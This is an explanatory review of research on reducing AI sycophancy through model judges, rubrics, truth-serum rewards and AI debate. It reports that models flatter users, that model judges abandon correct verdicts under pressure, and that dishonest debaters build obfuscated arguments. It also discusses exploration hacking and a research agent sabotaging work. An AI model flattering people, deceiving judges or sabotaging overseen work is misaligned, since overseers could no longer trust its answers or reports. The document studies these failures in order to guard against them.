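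A small sample of human labels can be enough to correct a model judge's average bias. As a simplified example, suppose the judge picks the more agreeable answer in 70% of 100,000 pairs. People also label 1,000 of those pairs, and on that sample the judge picks the agreeable answer 10 percentage points more often than they do. Subtracting those 10 points gives an estimate that people would pick the agreeable answer in 60% of all the pairs. If the judge and the people disagree on 30% of pairs, the correction is accurate to within about 3 points. But the judge may have different biases on medical questions, poems and quarrels, and each would need its own sample.

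The correction also moves the judge's labels towards those of the human labellers. If the labellers favour flattery, an accurate correction brings that preference back into the labels. To reduce sycophancy, the small human sample has to be better than ordinary preference data. For example, experts could check whether each user's claim is true.

### The effect of the rubric

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether a judge's written instructions can make a model more sycophantic even when the instructions never mention agreeing with false claims. They started with 3,602 values and groups of values, such as empathy, thoroughness and courtesy, that other researchers had identified in conversations between people and AI. Claude 4 Sonnet rated how likely each one was to encourage sycophancy if a judge gave it too much weight. For each of the 200 highest-rated, the researchers asked whether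 a judge focused on that value would prefer the sycophantic or the appropriate answer in 20 test scenarios. They chose 20 distinct values from the 50 that most often led to the sycophantic answer.

Claude Opus then wrote two rubrics for each value, one that emphasised it and one that favoured its opposite. The prompt didn't mention sycophancy, but some of the rubrics clearly rewarded it. For instance, the rubric emphasising social harmony favours responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". Its counterpart favours factual corrections even when they cause friction.

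The model in training was Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model from Meta. For each prompt it wrote eight answers, which a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, scored from 1 to 5 under one of the rubrics. The training algorithm, GRPO, compares each answer's reward $r_i$ with the others in its group:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s_r}$$

Here $\bar{r}$ is the group's average reward and $s_r$ is its standard deviation. Answers with a positive $\hat{A}_i$ become more likely. Suppose three of the eight answers endorse the Great Wall legend and score 4, while five correct it and score 3. Then $\hat{A}_i$ is about +1.29 for the endorsements and −0.77 for the corrections. Scores of 5 and 1 would give the same values. Even a slight preference for agreement can therefore have a large effect on training when nothing else separates the answers.

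Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained 40 models this way, one for each rubric, plus one with a neutral judge. They used about 31,000 prompts and 1,000 training steps, then measured each model's inappropriate agreement on 3,328 messages.

| Judge's rubric | Inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| Emphasises the value (average of 20) | 39.88% |
| Neutral | 37.89% |
| Favours the opposite (average of 20) | 36.93% |

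For all 20 values, the model trained under the emphasising rubric more often agreed inappropriately than its counterpart did. The average gap was 2.95 percentage points, and the largest was 5.98 points, for supportiveness. The average gap had been 0.34 points after 10 steps and 1.66 after 500, so it might have kept growing with more training.

This is strong evidence that a rubric can affect sycophancy, because the two models in each pair had the same starting point, training prompts and judge. The effect is modest, though, given that the researchers looked for values that would produce it. When they repeated the experiment with 20 randomly chosen values, emphasising some, such as self-expression, increased inappropriate agreement, while emphasising others, such as intellectual objectivity or clinical precision, reduced it.

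Bhattacharjee and colleagues caution that they used one base model and one training algorithm, and that their results don't estimate how common or severe the problem is in deployed systems. They didn't train a version on human labels, so the experiment can't show whether a neutral AI judge is better than a human rater. None of the test messages contained a claim labelled valid, so a model that contradicted people too readily would look less sycophantic.

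### Unreliable raters and judges

The human labels that a model would replace aren't perfectly stable. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people compare pairs of AI answers and explain their choices. On some trials, the explanation page secretly presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants failed to notice 91% of these swaps, an effect psychologists call choice blindness, and some confidently praised the answer they had just rejected.

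The result suggests that people's explanations are a poor check on their labels. It doesn't show that the original choices were arbitrary, because the explanation page no longer displayed the two answers side by side. Someone can choose an answer for a good reason and still fail to recognise that answer later, particularly when both answers are unfamiliar and fairly similar.

Wu ran a related test on 15 language models acting as judges. After each model chose between two answers and gave its reasons, Wu calmly told it that it had chosen the other one. Nine models almost never accepted this false claim, and the other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33.0% of the time. Some judges relied on rereading their own reasons to reject the claim. DeepSeek-R1 accepted it 1.5% of the time when its first reply included reasons, but 51.7% of the time when that reply contained only its choice.

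Direct pressure was much more effective. In another condition, the message correctly described the model's choice but pressed the model to change it. Across the 13 models with a clean test, the median rate of giving in was 91.4%. So a judge may know which answer it chose and still abandon that answer to please someone. Ordinary RLAIF avoids this problem because the judge gives its verdict once and nobody argues with it. A developer who questions the verdicts in conversation could easily make them worse.

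Wu also showed how developers might overlook bad labels, whoever produced them. When he randomly reversed 10% of the labels in a human preference dataset, a small reward model's accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points. Reversing about 16% halved the average gap between its scores for better and worse answers. For a larger reward model, halving the gap took about 33%. Errors on close calls did far more damage than the same number of errors on easy pairs. A judge's preference for agreement would cause systematic rather than random errors, so these thresholds don't carry over directly, but good overall accuracy doesn't rule out a serious problem.

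### A reward without labels or a judge

In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) tried to avoid both human labels and a separate judge. Their reward uses the Bayesian Truth Serum, a survey method designed to encourage honest answers when nobody can check them. It rewards answers that are more common than respondents predicted.

In this case, the respondents are 64 answers that the model samples for one true-or-false question, after a user has stated an opinion. Each response includes an answer and a prediction of how often people would answer "true". The reward for response $i$ is

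$$R_i = \log\frac{\bar{x}_{a_i}}{\bar{y}_{a_i}} - \mathrm{KL}(\bar{x}\,\|\,y_i)$$

where $a_i$ is its answer, $\bar{x}$ gives the actual share of each answer in the group, $\bar{y}$ is the geometric mean of the predictions, and $y_i$ is the response's own prediction. The information score, on the left, rewards surprisingly common answers. The prediction score, on the right, penalises inaccurate predictions.

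Suppose the user believes the Great Wall legend, and 40% of the sampled answers reject it, although the prediction given with every response was that only 25% would. An answer that rejects the legend gets an information score of $\log(0.40/0.25)$, or 0.47, while one that endorses it gets $\log(0.60/0.75)$, or −0.22. The reward therefore favours the correction, even though it is the minority answer, whereas a simple majority vote would favour the legend.

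Mytsyk and colleagues prove that, in a large enough group of responses, following the user's view earns less reward on average than giving the answer the model supports. The proof assumes that the responses behave like rational survey respondents with accurate expectations of one another. It doesn't show that training will lead to honest answers, and the method can't correct the model when its sincere answer is wrong.

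Their main experiment used SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters. They trained it on 800 questions and tested it on 100 others, asking each with and without a user's opinion. Before training, adding the opinion changed 23% of its answers. Afterwards, it changed 4%, and accuracy in the presence of an opinion rose from 80% to 93%. But changing the reward could make sycophancy worse:

| Reward used to train SmolLM3 | Change in answers altered by the opinion (points) | Change in accuracy with an opinion (points) |
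|---|---|---|
| Full Bayesian Truth Serum | −19.0 | +13.0 |
| Prediction score only | −13.6 | +11.0 |
| Information score only | +24.5 | −29.0 |
| Robust Bayesian Truth Serum | +11.3 | −13.0 |
| Known correct answers | −18.0 | +17.0 |

With the information score alone, nothing kept the predictions accurate, and following the user could become the surprisingly common answer. The researchers expected this failure, but were surprised that the prediction score worked nearly as well alone as the two scores combined, since it doesn't depend on which answer a response gives. One possible explanation is that the prompt itself discouraged agreement by telling the model about the reward. A variant called Robust Bayesian Truth Serum has stronger theoretical guarantees for small groups, but it lacks the extra reward for rarer answers that Mytsyk and colleagues suspect reduces sycophancy.

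The full reward also gave mixed results on four other models. Changes caused by the opinion became less common in Phi-3 but slightly more common in Llama 3.2, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, by 0.7 to 3.0 points. Those increases may be due to chance, because the test used only 100 questions and one training run per model. In a separate test of repeated pressure over five turns, all five models held their position longer on average, and the improvement was statistically significant in three.

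So the method can work without labels, but not yet reliably, and it takes a lot of computation. Training SmolLM3 on synthetic examples with known answers, following Wei and colleagues, reduced the share of changed answers to 1% with about an eightieth of the computation. The Bayesian Truth Serum is most attractive where answers are hard to check, but the experiments covered only questions with a fixed set of options. Researchers would still need to show that it works on tasks such as writing a poem or giving advice.

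### Where the human judgement goes

One objection to RLAIF is that it still depends on human judgement, but at an earlier stage. People write the principles, or choose the model that writes them, and the judge's training reflects earlier human choices. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) also warns of "sycophancy loops", in which a model inherits the flaws of the AI that judged it and may amplify them. If that model later becomes a judge, it can pass them on.

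Bai and colleagues reply that written principles are easier to inspect than a large collection of labels. Nobody can read tens of thousands of comparisons and understand their combined effect, but a careful reader could spot the line about avoiding corrections in the social harmony rubric before training begins. Developers can also score each standard separately. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes a method with separate preference models for qualities such as toxicity and factuality. A pleasant but false answer would then get a low factuality score, which a single overall score could hide.

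A clear rubric doesn't guarantee a good judge. In the experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, even rubrics that explicitly required correction lowered inappropriate agreement by only about one percentage point compared with the neutral judge. Small models and short training may partly explain the small effect. Habits the judge has already learned, which don't appear in the rubric's text, may also affect how it applies a sensible instruction.

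Choosing a judge that hasn't learned from human preferences might help. Lee and colleagues used one that had instruction tuning but no reinforcement learning. But Wei and colleagues found that instruction tuning alone can make a model repeat users' opinions more often, so this isn't a guarantee. A more direct check is to give the judge pairs of answers where the user is known to be right or wrong and see which answers it prefers. People still have to establish who is right, but for far fewer pairs than an ordinary preference dataset contains.

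## The argument for debate and its theoretical limits

Debate is meant for questions whose answers developers don't already know, and which they therefore can't use to test a model judge. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two models to argue against each other before a human judge, in the hope that each would expose the other's mistakes. Debate might also discourage flattery, because a model that tells people what they want to hear gives its opponent something to attack. The paper supports the proposal with a result from complexity theory and one small experiment. Later work found a serious gap in the theory and has partly closed it.

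### The game

Both debaters see the question and state their answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements until they reach a limit, and the judge decides who won. Irving and colleagues suggest telling the judge to choose whoever said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, so whatever one debater gains, the other loses.

The model trains by self-play, the method that the program AlphaZero used to reach a superhuman level at Go. Copies of one model play both sides, and reinforcement learning makes the winning statements more likely. The opponent improves along with the model, so the game doesn't become too easy. After training, developers can skip the debate and give users the model's opening answer.

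Suppose two debaters argue about where a judge should go on holiday. One proposes Alaska and the other Bali, and the judge prefers Bali because it sounds warmer. Alaska's advocate then points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bali's advocate replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge might have felt sure after any of these statements, so the debate should continue until one side can say nothing more to change the judge's mind. The debaters follow a single line of argument instead of listing every point about beaches and weather, and a debater who switches from Alaska to Hawaii halfway through has conceded and should lose.

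The argument for debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the claim holds, a debater's best strategy is to tell the truth, because a lie gives the opponent a way to win. They treat it as an empirical claim that may be true in some settings and false in others.

Irving and colleagues suggest saving human time by training a reward model on some human verdicts and using it to judge most of the debates, as in ordinary RLHF. They expect the reward model to need less data than the debaters do, because judging a debate should be easier than taking part in one.

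### Why a short debate could settle a large question

Complexity theory classifies problems by how the time or memory a computer needs to solve them grows with their size. P contains problems a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square. NP contains problems where a computer can check a proof of a "yes" answer in polynomial time, even if finding the proof takes far longer. For example, a completed sudoku is easy to check even when the puzzle was hard to solve. PSPACE contains problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, such as working out who wins a board game with a limited number of moves if both sides play perfectly.

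Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a reliable algorithm $H$ that runs in polynomial time. Alone, $H$ can solve the problems in P. If a model proposes an answer with supporting evidence and $H$ checks it, as a rater does in ordinary human feedback, they can solve the problems in NP. In a debate, the answer to a question $q$ is "yes" if

$$\exists x_0\,\forall x_1\,\exists x_2 \cdots\; H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots) = 1$$

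This means the proposer has an opening statement $x_0$ such that, whatever the critic replies in $x_1$, the proposer has a statement $x_2$, and so on until $H$ rules for the proposer. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the size of the question, such debates can solve every problem in PSPACE. Most computer scientists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP, though nobody has proved it.

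Counting prime numbers is a small example. Suppose a proposer claims there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are six. The proposer has to say how many are in each half of the range, and the critic picks a half where the count is wrong. They repeat this until only one number is left.

| Step | Proposer's claim | Critic challenges |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 primes from 1 to 8, and 3 from 9 to 16 | 9 to 16 |
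| 2 | 1 prime from 9 to 12, and 2 from 13 to 16 | 13 to 16 |
| 3 | 1 prime from 13 to 14, and 1 from 15 to 16 | 15 to 16 |
| 4 | 15 is prime, and 16 is not | 15 |

The judge only has to check that the counts add up at each step and that 15 isn't prime. If the proposer starts with a false total, the count for at least one half must be wrong at each step, so the critic always has something to challenge. Doubling the range adds just one step, so a debate about the primes up to a billion would take about 30 steps.

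The theorem assumes a judge who makes no mistakes and debaters who play perfectly with unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues present it as an analogy and don't expect real models to solve every problem in PSPACE. The theorem gives some reason to think that a weak judge can supervise a much stronger model, but only if the judge gets the last step right.

### A first test with handwritten digits

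Language models in 2018 were too weak to debate, so Irving and colleagues tested debate on images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Both debaters saw the whole image, while the judge, a small neural network, saw only the pixels they revealed. One debater argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. They took turns revealing pixels, four or six in total, and the judge chose the digit it rated more likely of the two. The judge had already been trained to recognise digits from the same number of randomly chosen pixels.

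The last two columns of the table give the share of games that the honest debater won.

| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Debate, liar names a digit at the start | Debate, liar names no digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% | 59.7% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% | 74.4% |

The results in the third column are better than they may look, because the honest debater had to beat all nine possible false digits to win an image. Making the liar commit to one digit had a large effect, because a liar who named no digit could adapt during the game and won if the judge settled on any wrong answer.

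This experiment tested debate between players that already played well, not whether training could produce such players. The debaters chose each pixel by simulating 10,000 continuations of the game, with full access to the judge. They also couldn't lie about a pixel, whereas a debater using language can invent evidence. In most of the successful lies, the debater passed off another digit as an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect this was because debaters could reveal only pixels with ink, so the honest debater couldn't show the judge a blank space where an 8 would have had a line.

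### Why debate might make a model less sycophantic

The argument that debate would reduce sycophancy assumes that the opponent gains by exposing flattery, that the judge isn't the person being flattered, and that the dispute reduces to a claim the judge can check.

In the Great Wall poster example, a critic can win by pointing out how narrow the Wall is. Ordinary RLHF has no opponent with a reason to point this out. But a debater is rewarded for exposing flattery only if this persuades the judge. Suppose that without a debate, a judge would choose the answer endorsing the legend 73% of the time, and that hearing the critic lowers this to 55%. The critic has helped, but endorsing the legend still wins more often than correcting it, so training would continue to favour it. Both debaters might also endorse the legend, since the rules allow them to give the same answer.

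Irving and colleagues admit that training a very capable model to be convincing sounds dangerous. They considered rewarding both debaters when both are honest, but decided this would probably make things worse. Nobody has a definition of honesty to apply in advance, and the debaters could collude on lies that sound consistent.

In both debate and ordinary RLHF, the judge can be someone other than the user, but any judge will have beliefs of their own. Irving and colleagues cite research on belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion seems true. They suggest taking a majority vote, giving more weight to better judges, or finding out which questions people judge badly. A vote wouldn't help if most of the judges shared a false belief. Model judges have other weaknesses. For example, Zachary Kenton of Google DeepMind notes in Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI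 Models Converge on Truth* that they can be influenced by who had the last word.

The Wall's width can settle a debate about it, but there may be no such fact to settle whether a user's poem is moving. The critic can show that the rhyme scheme breaks down in the third verse, but whether that spoils the poem is a matter of taste. In the same article, Sandra Wachter, who studies ethics and law at the Oxford Internet Institute, objects that early tests of debate between language models used questions with clearly right or wrong answers.

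Irving and colleagues would let a debater win by showing that a question has no confident answer, for example because Bali and Alaska are too different to compare as vacation destinations. This might discourage a model from confidently calling a poem brilliant. But if judges accept this argument too easily, debaters will learn to claim that there is no confident answer even about questions that have one.

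### Arguments too large to refute

The prime-counting debate works only if the critic knows which half of the range has the wrong count. A real critic might know that the total is wrong without knowing where the mistake is. In *Debate update*, a 2020 report on debates between people, Barnes and Christiano found that dishonest debaters could often exploit this by constructing what they called an obfuscated argument, which both sides know is wrong but in which neither can find the error.

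One example uses RSA-2048, a number hundreds of digits long that nobody has factored. A quick test proves that it isn't prime, but doesn't reveal its factors. A dishonest debater can still argue that it's prime by splitting the possible factors into a lower and an upper range, then claiming that the lower range contains no factors and that the upper range contains none either. At least one of these claims is false, but an opponent who could reliably tell which could also factor the number, and some widely used encryption is secure only because factoring such numbers is impractical.

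An honest argument can look much the same to the judge as a flawed one. Suppose two arguments each have 1,000 steps that all need to be right, and one argument has a single error. A judge who checks ten of its steps at random has a 1% chance of finding the error. For both arguments, one debater says a flaw is unlikely, the other says there must be one somewhere, and the steps the judge checks are almost always correct.

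Barnes and Christiano studied debates over physics questions about icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument for every question. The debater picks a related claim that is probably true if its answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if its answer is wrong, then argues that the claim supports the answer. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to make the wrong answer look sound. Honest arguments also grew long, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single step to reach the right verdict.

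Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate may be reliable only for arguments that are small enough to search for errors or robust enough to hold despite a few errors. Experts know many things that they can't justify with such arguments, because their confidence comes from long experience. This matters for sycophancy when users present their own complicated arguments. A critic might suspect correctly that a user's 40-page proof is wrong and still lose to a proposer who praises it, because the critic can't say which line fails.

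### Debate with limited computing power

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids obfuscation by making the proposer write out the whole argument in steps that a person could check. The critic points to one step, and the judge examines only that step. In the simplest version, an honest debater needs only slightly more computation than the task itself takes, and can beat a dishonest opponent that has unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements per debate stays the same however long the argument is.

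People don't always agree, so in another version the proposer predicts how opinion will divide. In the paper's example, a model reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn has to leave out studies with clear flaws. It leaves out one study and predicts that 75% of people would see the flaw. If the critic objects, human raters look at that study, and the proposer wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 75%. The number of judgements now depends on how sensitive the final answer is to the raters' opinions. If changing those opinions by one percentage point changes the chance of a "yes" by up to $K$ points, the number of judgements grows with $K^2$.

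For long tasks, this could save a lot of human work. A rater could help train a contract-drafting model by reading only a few sentences of each contract. But the proof assumes that a patient person could check the full argument and that the debaters can predict human judgements very accurately. It also defines correctness by those judgements. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when people are wrong about some of the questions. If raters mistake flattery for good advice, a debater that is honest in this technical sense would defend the flattery.

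Writing everything out may also be impossible. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the version of a computation that people can judge may be far too long for a model to produce, even when the model's own version is short. Debaters could then explore only part of the argument, which would bring back the problem of obfuscation.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change the critic's job so that it no longer has to find the error. A prover breaks a claim into subclaims, and an estimator says how likely they are to be true, both individually and in combination. The prover then picks one subclaim and says whether its probability is too low, too high or about right. The debate continues with that subclaim, and people judge only the final one. In that last round, the prover receives

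$$a\,(h - \hat p)$$

and the estimator loses the same amount. Here $h$ is 1 if the human judge accepts the subclaim and 0 otherwise, and $\hat p$ is the estimator's probability. The prover chooses $a$, which is 1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". If the estimator's probabilities are accurate, the prover can't expect to gain by challenging them.

Suppose a dishonest prover supports a false claim with ten subclaims. The argument works only if all ten are true, but one is false, and neither debater knows which. The estimator can say that exactly one is false and that each has a 90% chance of being true, which is consistent with rejecting the main claim. The prover can challenge any of the ten, but doesn't know whether 90% is too high or too low for that one, so the obfuscated argument no longer wins.

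An honest prover could lose in the same way, because the estimator can cast a little doubt on every part of a true argument. The proof therefore requires the honest argument to be stable. If each subclaim has at most a probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong, then

$$P(\text{wrong conclusion}) \le \rho\,\varepsilon$$

where a smaller $\rho$ means a more robust argument. When a conclusion needs all ten subclaims, $\rho$ is 10, and a 10% doubt about each could be enough to make the conclusion certainly wrong. The paper contrasts this with the claim that most studies show a drug to be effective. If two-thirds of the studies do, $\rho$ is 4, so a 10% doubt about each study leaves at most a 40% chance that the majority is wrong.

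Under these conditions, an honest prover earns a guaranteed average reward against any estimator. A good estimator can limit a prover who often lies to a lower reward, even when the prover's argument is unstable. A true but fragile argument may therefore lose, but obfuscation doesn't help a false argument on average.

The guarantee doesn't cover every individual question, and the method may require a lot of computation. The bound on the estimator's computation includes a factor of $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of subclaims in a round. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. The proof shows only that a good estimator exists. The procedure that constructs it needs the correct answers, so developers couldn't use it for training. The theory is still changing, and the July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint.

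### What must hold for training to produce honesty

Even if honesty is the best strategy in a debate, training might not find it. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. This one is about an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by producing false results.

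| The developer must show that | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Training has found nearly the best way to play | The model avoids trying certain winning arguments, so training never reinforces them |
| Playing well means being honest in almost every case | Obfuscated arguments win, the argument is unstable, or judges make systematic mistakes |
| The model stays honest in use | New tasks differ from the training tasks, or the model behaved well only during training |
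| The remaining mistakes can't cause serious harm | Several bad actions together are enough to sabotage the research |

Buhl and colleagues call the first of these failures exploration hacking, and say that nobody yet knows how to rule it out. To keep the model honest in use, they would continue to train it on debates about its work, so the judging would have to continue for as long as the company used the model.

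A model trained to imitate human judges would give most of the verdicts, but people would still supply the judgements it learns from. Developers would have to check that those judgements are right and that the model imitates them accurately. Buhl and colleagues worry mainly about systematic errors, which would include a preference for agreeable answers. They suggest comparing human verdicts with known answers in subjects such as mathematics, but warn that good judgement there may not carry over to questions without known answers. They also suggest letting debaters block questions on which people are likely to be biased.

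They conclude that the argument isn't strong with current techniques. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises this kind of work more broadly, arguing that it departs from practice in safety-critical industries, where a safety case guides decisions throughout a system's life. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) adds that even honest debaters may reveal information in the transcript that they shouldn't.

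The safety case also covers less than a chat assistant would need. Buhl and colleagues define honesty as giving correct answers and exclude questions that involve value judgements, which would rule out much of the advice and feedback people ask for. They acknowledge that debating whether a statement is true might not catch statements that are true but subtly misleading. For example, a reply could flatter a poet without saying anything false by praising the poem's two good lines and leaving out the rest.

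## Experiments on whether debate helps a judge

Before training models by debate, researchers can test whether a judge reaches the correct verdict more often after reading a debate. The debaters in these experiments are people or ordinary language models following instructions, and nobody trains them on the verdicts. If debate doesn't help the judge, rewarding the winner is unlikely to make a model more honest.

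Experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, where one adviser argues for an answer and the judge decides whether to believe it. In most versions, the researchers choose the answer, which is wrong half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), models that argued for false claims persuaded people with low confidence as easily as models that argued for true ones.

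### Stories the judge hasn't read

Early tests used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science fiction stories. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 writers to argue for either the right answer or a tempting wrong one, and to support it with short excerpts from the story. Then 194 online workers had 90 seconds to choose between the two answers. All could scan the story, and some also saw the excerpts, with or without the arguments. The excerpts made the workers more accurate, but the arguments had no clear effect.

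These arguments didn't respond to each other, so *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added counter-arguments. This time, 16 selected judges had up to five minutes per judgement. They chose the right answer 74.8% of the time with excerpts alone, 72.8% with arguments and 72.2% after reading the counter-arguments too. The differences weren't statistically significant.

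Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, got a clearly positive result with a different design. The judge never saw the story, and most of the debaters had experience in competitive debating. Each debater could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation that the software marked as genuine. The judge could ask questions and decide when to stop. To encourage honest and efficient judging, the researchers gave each judge a score of

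$$\log_2 p - 0.05\,t$$

where $p$ is the probability the judge finally gave to the right answer and $t$ is the number of times they asked for another round. A judge who asked for two more rounds and ended up 90% sure of the right answer would score −0.25. Being 90% sure of the wrong answer would score −3.42.

Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy, and the debates were about a third shorter. In 46% of the mistaken debate verdicts, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In consultancies, 52% of the mistakes happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. Michael and colleagues therefore expect debate to become more reliable, and consultancy less reliable, as debaters and consultants become more skilled. But when GPT-4 played the debaters and the consultant, they found no difference between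 the two methods, possibly because it wasn't yet good enough at either arguing or deceiving.

Later models were more useful as debaters. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) compared 23 configurations of language models on questions about stories the judges could not see. Judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, and human judges were up to 88% accurate.

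Hiding the story puts the judge in the position of supervising a model that knows much more than they do. This worked as intended for Michael and colleagues, whose judges began 91% of debates between 45% and 55% sure of either answer. But a debate can then help simply by showing the judge parts of the story, even if the judge learns nothing from the arguments. Debaters also couldn't fake a marked quotation, just as the debaters in Irving and colleagues' experiment couldn't lie about a pixel.

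A rater judging a summary of a book they haven't read is in a similar position to a judge who can't read the story. But someone judging the caption about the Great Wall can see the whole answer and needs help noticing what is wrong with it. Results from experiments with hidden stories may not apply here, and debate's advantage weakens when the judge can read the story.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested both situations, with weaker models judging stronger ones on reading, mathematics, coding, logic and image questions. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. But outside the hidden-text tasks, debate had little or no advantage over having the judge answer alone.

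Comparing debate with consultancy may favour debate, because a consultant who must argue for a wrong answer half the time is less reliable than most assistants. Michael and colleagues describe consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF, meant to elicit dishonest behaviour such as sycophancy. When Kenton and colleagues let the adviser choose its own side, a weak judge was still less likely to reinforce wrong answers in a debate than in a consultancy.

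### A critic for code and puzzles

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) gave the judge the complete problem and didn't require either debater to defend an answer it had judged wrong. The proposer writes a solution, the critic states whether it agrees, and both write two rounds of speeches. The judge, a weaker model, reads everything and decides whether the solution is correct. The proposer and critic can both win, unlike in the zero-sum game that Irving and colleagues proposed. In the consultancy version, the proposer defends the same solution without a critic.

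The researchers used 976 programming problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which a model works out a rule from example grids of coloured cells and applies it to a new grid. Hidden tests or answer keys determined whether each solution was correct, so the researchers could check every verdict without asking people.

They measured the judges by macro-F1, because accuracy can make a judge who approves of everything look good. Each kind of verdict gets a score:

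$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

For the verdict "correct", $TP$ is the number of correct solutions the judge accepts, $FP$ is the number of wrong solutions it accepts, and $FN$ is the number of correct solutions it rejects. The score for "incorrect" is computed the same way, except that $TP$ is the number of wrong solutions the judge rejects, and $FP$ and $FN$ are swapped. Macro-F1 is the average of the two scores.

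If 70 of 100 solutions are correct, a judge that accepts all 100 has an accuracy of 70%. Its F1 scores are 0.82 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", so its macro-F1, the average of the two, is 0.41. A judge that accepts 65 of the correct solutions and 10 of the wrong ones has an accuracy of 85% and a macro-F1 of 0.81.

The table compares debate with consultancy for five pairings of debaters and judges. The last column shows the share of all verdicts in which the judge accepted a wrong solution.

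| Debaters | Judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 (points) | 95% interval | Wrong solutions accepted, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 10.5 to 17.8 | 16.0% → 8.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 6.1 to 22.7 | 18.3% → 8.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 6.2 to 25.8 | 27.7% → 18.5% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | −0.9 to 3.7 | 13.5% → 13.5% |
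| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | −3.4 to 3.1 | 13.3% → 14.9% |

In the three pairings where debate helped, the judge's rate of accepting wrong solutions fell by 7.3 to 10.0 points, and it didn't reject more correct ones. In training, accepting a wrong solution rewards the model for a mistake. With a simpler prompt for the judge, the gain for the larger Qwen pairing was 7.3 points instead of 14.0, so Elasky and colleagues give the overall range of gains as 7 to 16 points.

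A developer who uses AI feedback might instead show the judge only the solution. Compared with that, debate still led the larger Qwen pairing's judge and Gemini 3 Flash to accept fewer wrong solutions. Opus 4.5 accepted slightly more wrong solutions with debate (18.5%, up from 16.0%), but it made far fewer mistakes overall because it rejected fewer correct ones.

### When a critic is worth adding

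Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps when the critic is better at recognising correct and wrong solutions than a judge who sees only the solution, and when the judge checks the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Both conditions held in the three pairings where debate helped, and both failed in the other two. It wasn't enough for a model to be better at checking solutions than at writing them, since this was true in all five pairings.

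One programming task was to build a tree (a branching diagram of connected nodes) in which the sizes of all the subtrees add up to a given total. The solution was wrong because it accepted totals too small for any tree. The judge in the larger Qwen pairing approved the solution when it saw nothing else. In the debate, the critic pointed out that a tree with $n$ nodes has a total of at least $2n - 1$. The judge then made up a test with three nodes, where the minimum is 5, and found that the solution failed.

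The judge from the gpt-oss family wrongly dismissed a similar objection. The critic pointed out that a program gave the wrong output for an input of zero. The judge claimed that the program had a special rule for zero, which it didn't, and approved the program with 99% confidence.

To see how common this was, Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus review a selection of verdicts. Among the correct ones, the gpt-oss judge had done its own checking in 82% of consultancies but only 31% of debates. For the smaller Qwen pairing, the share fell from 67% to 53%. In the three pairings where debate helped, the share was at least 88% in both consultancies and debates. No person checked these reviews, but the drop for gpt-oss is probably too large for reviewing errors to explain.

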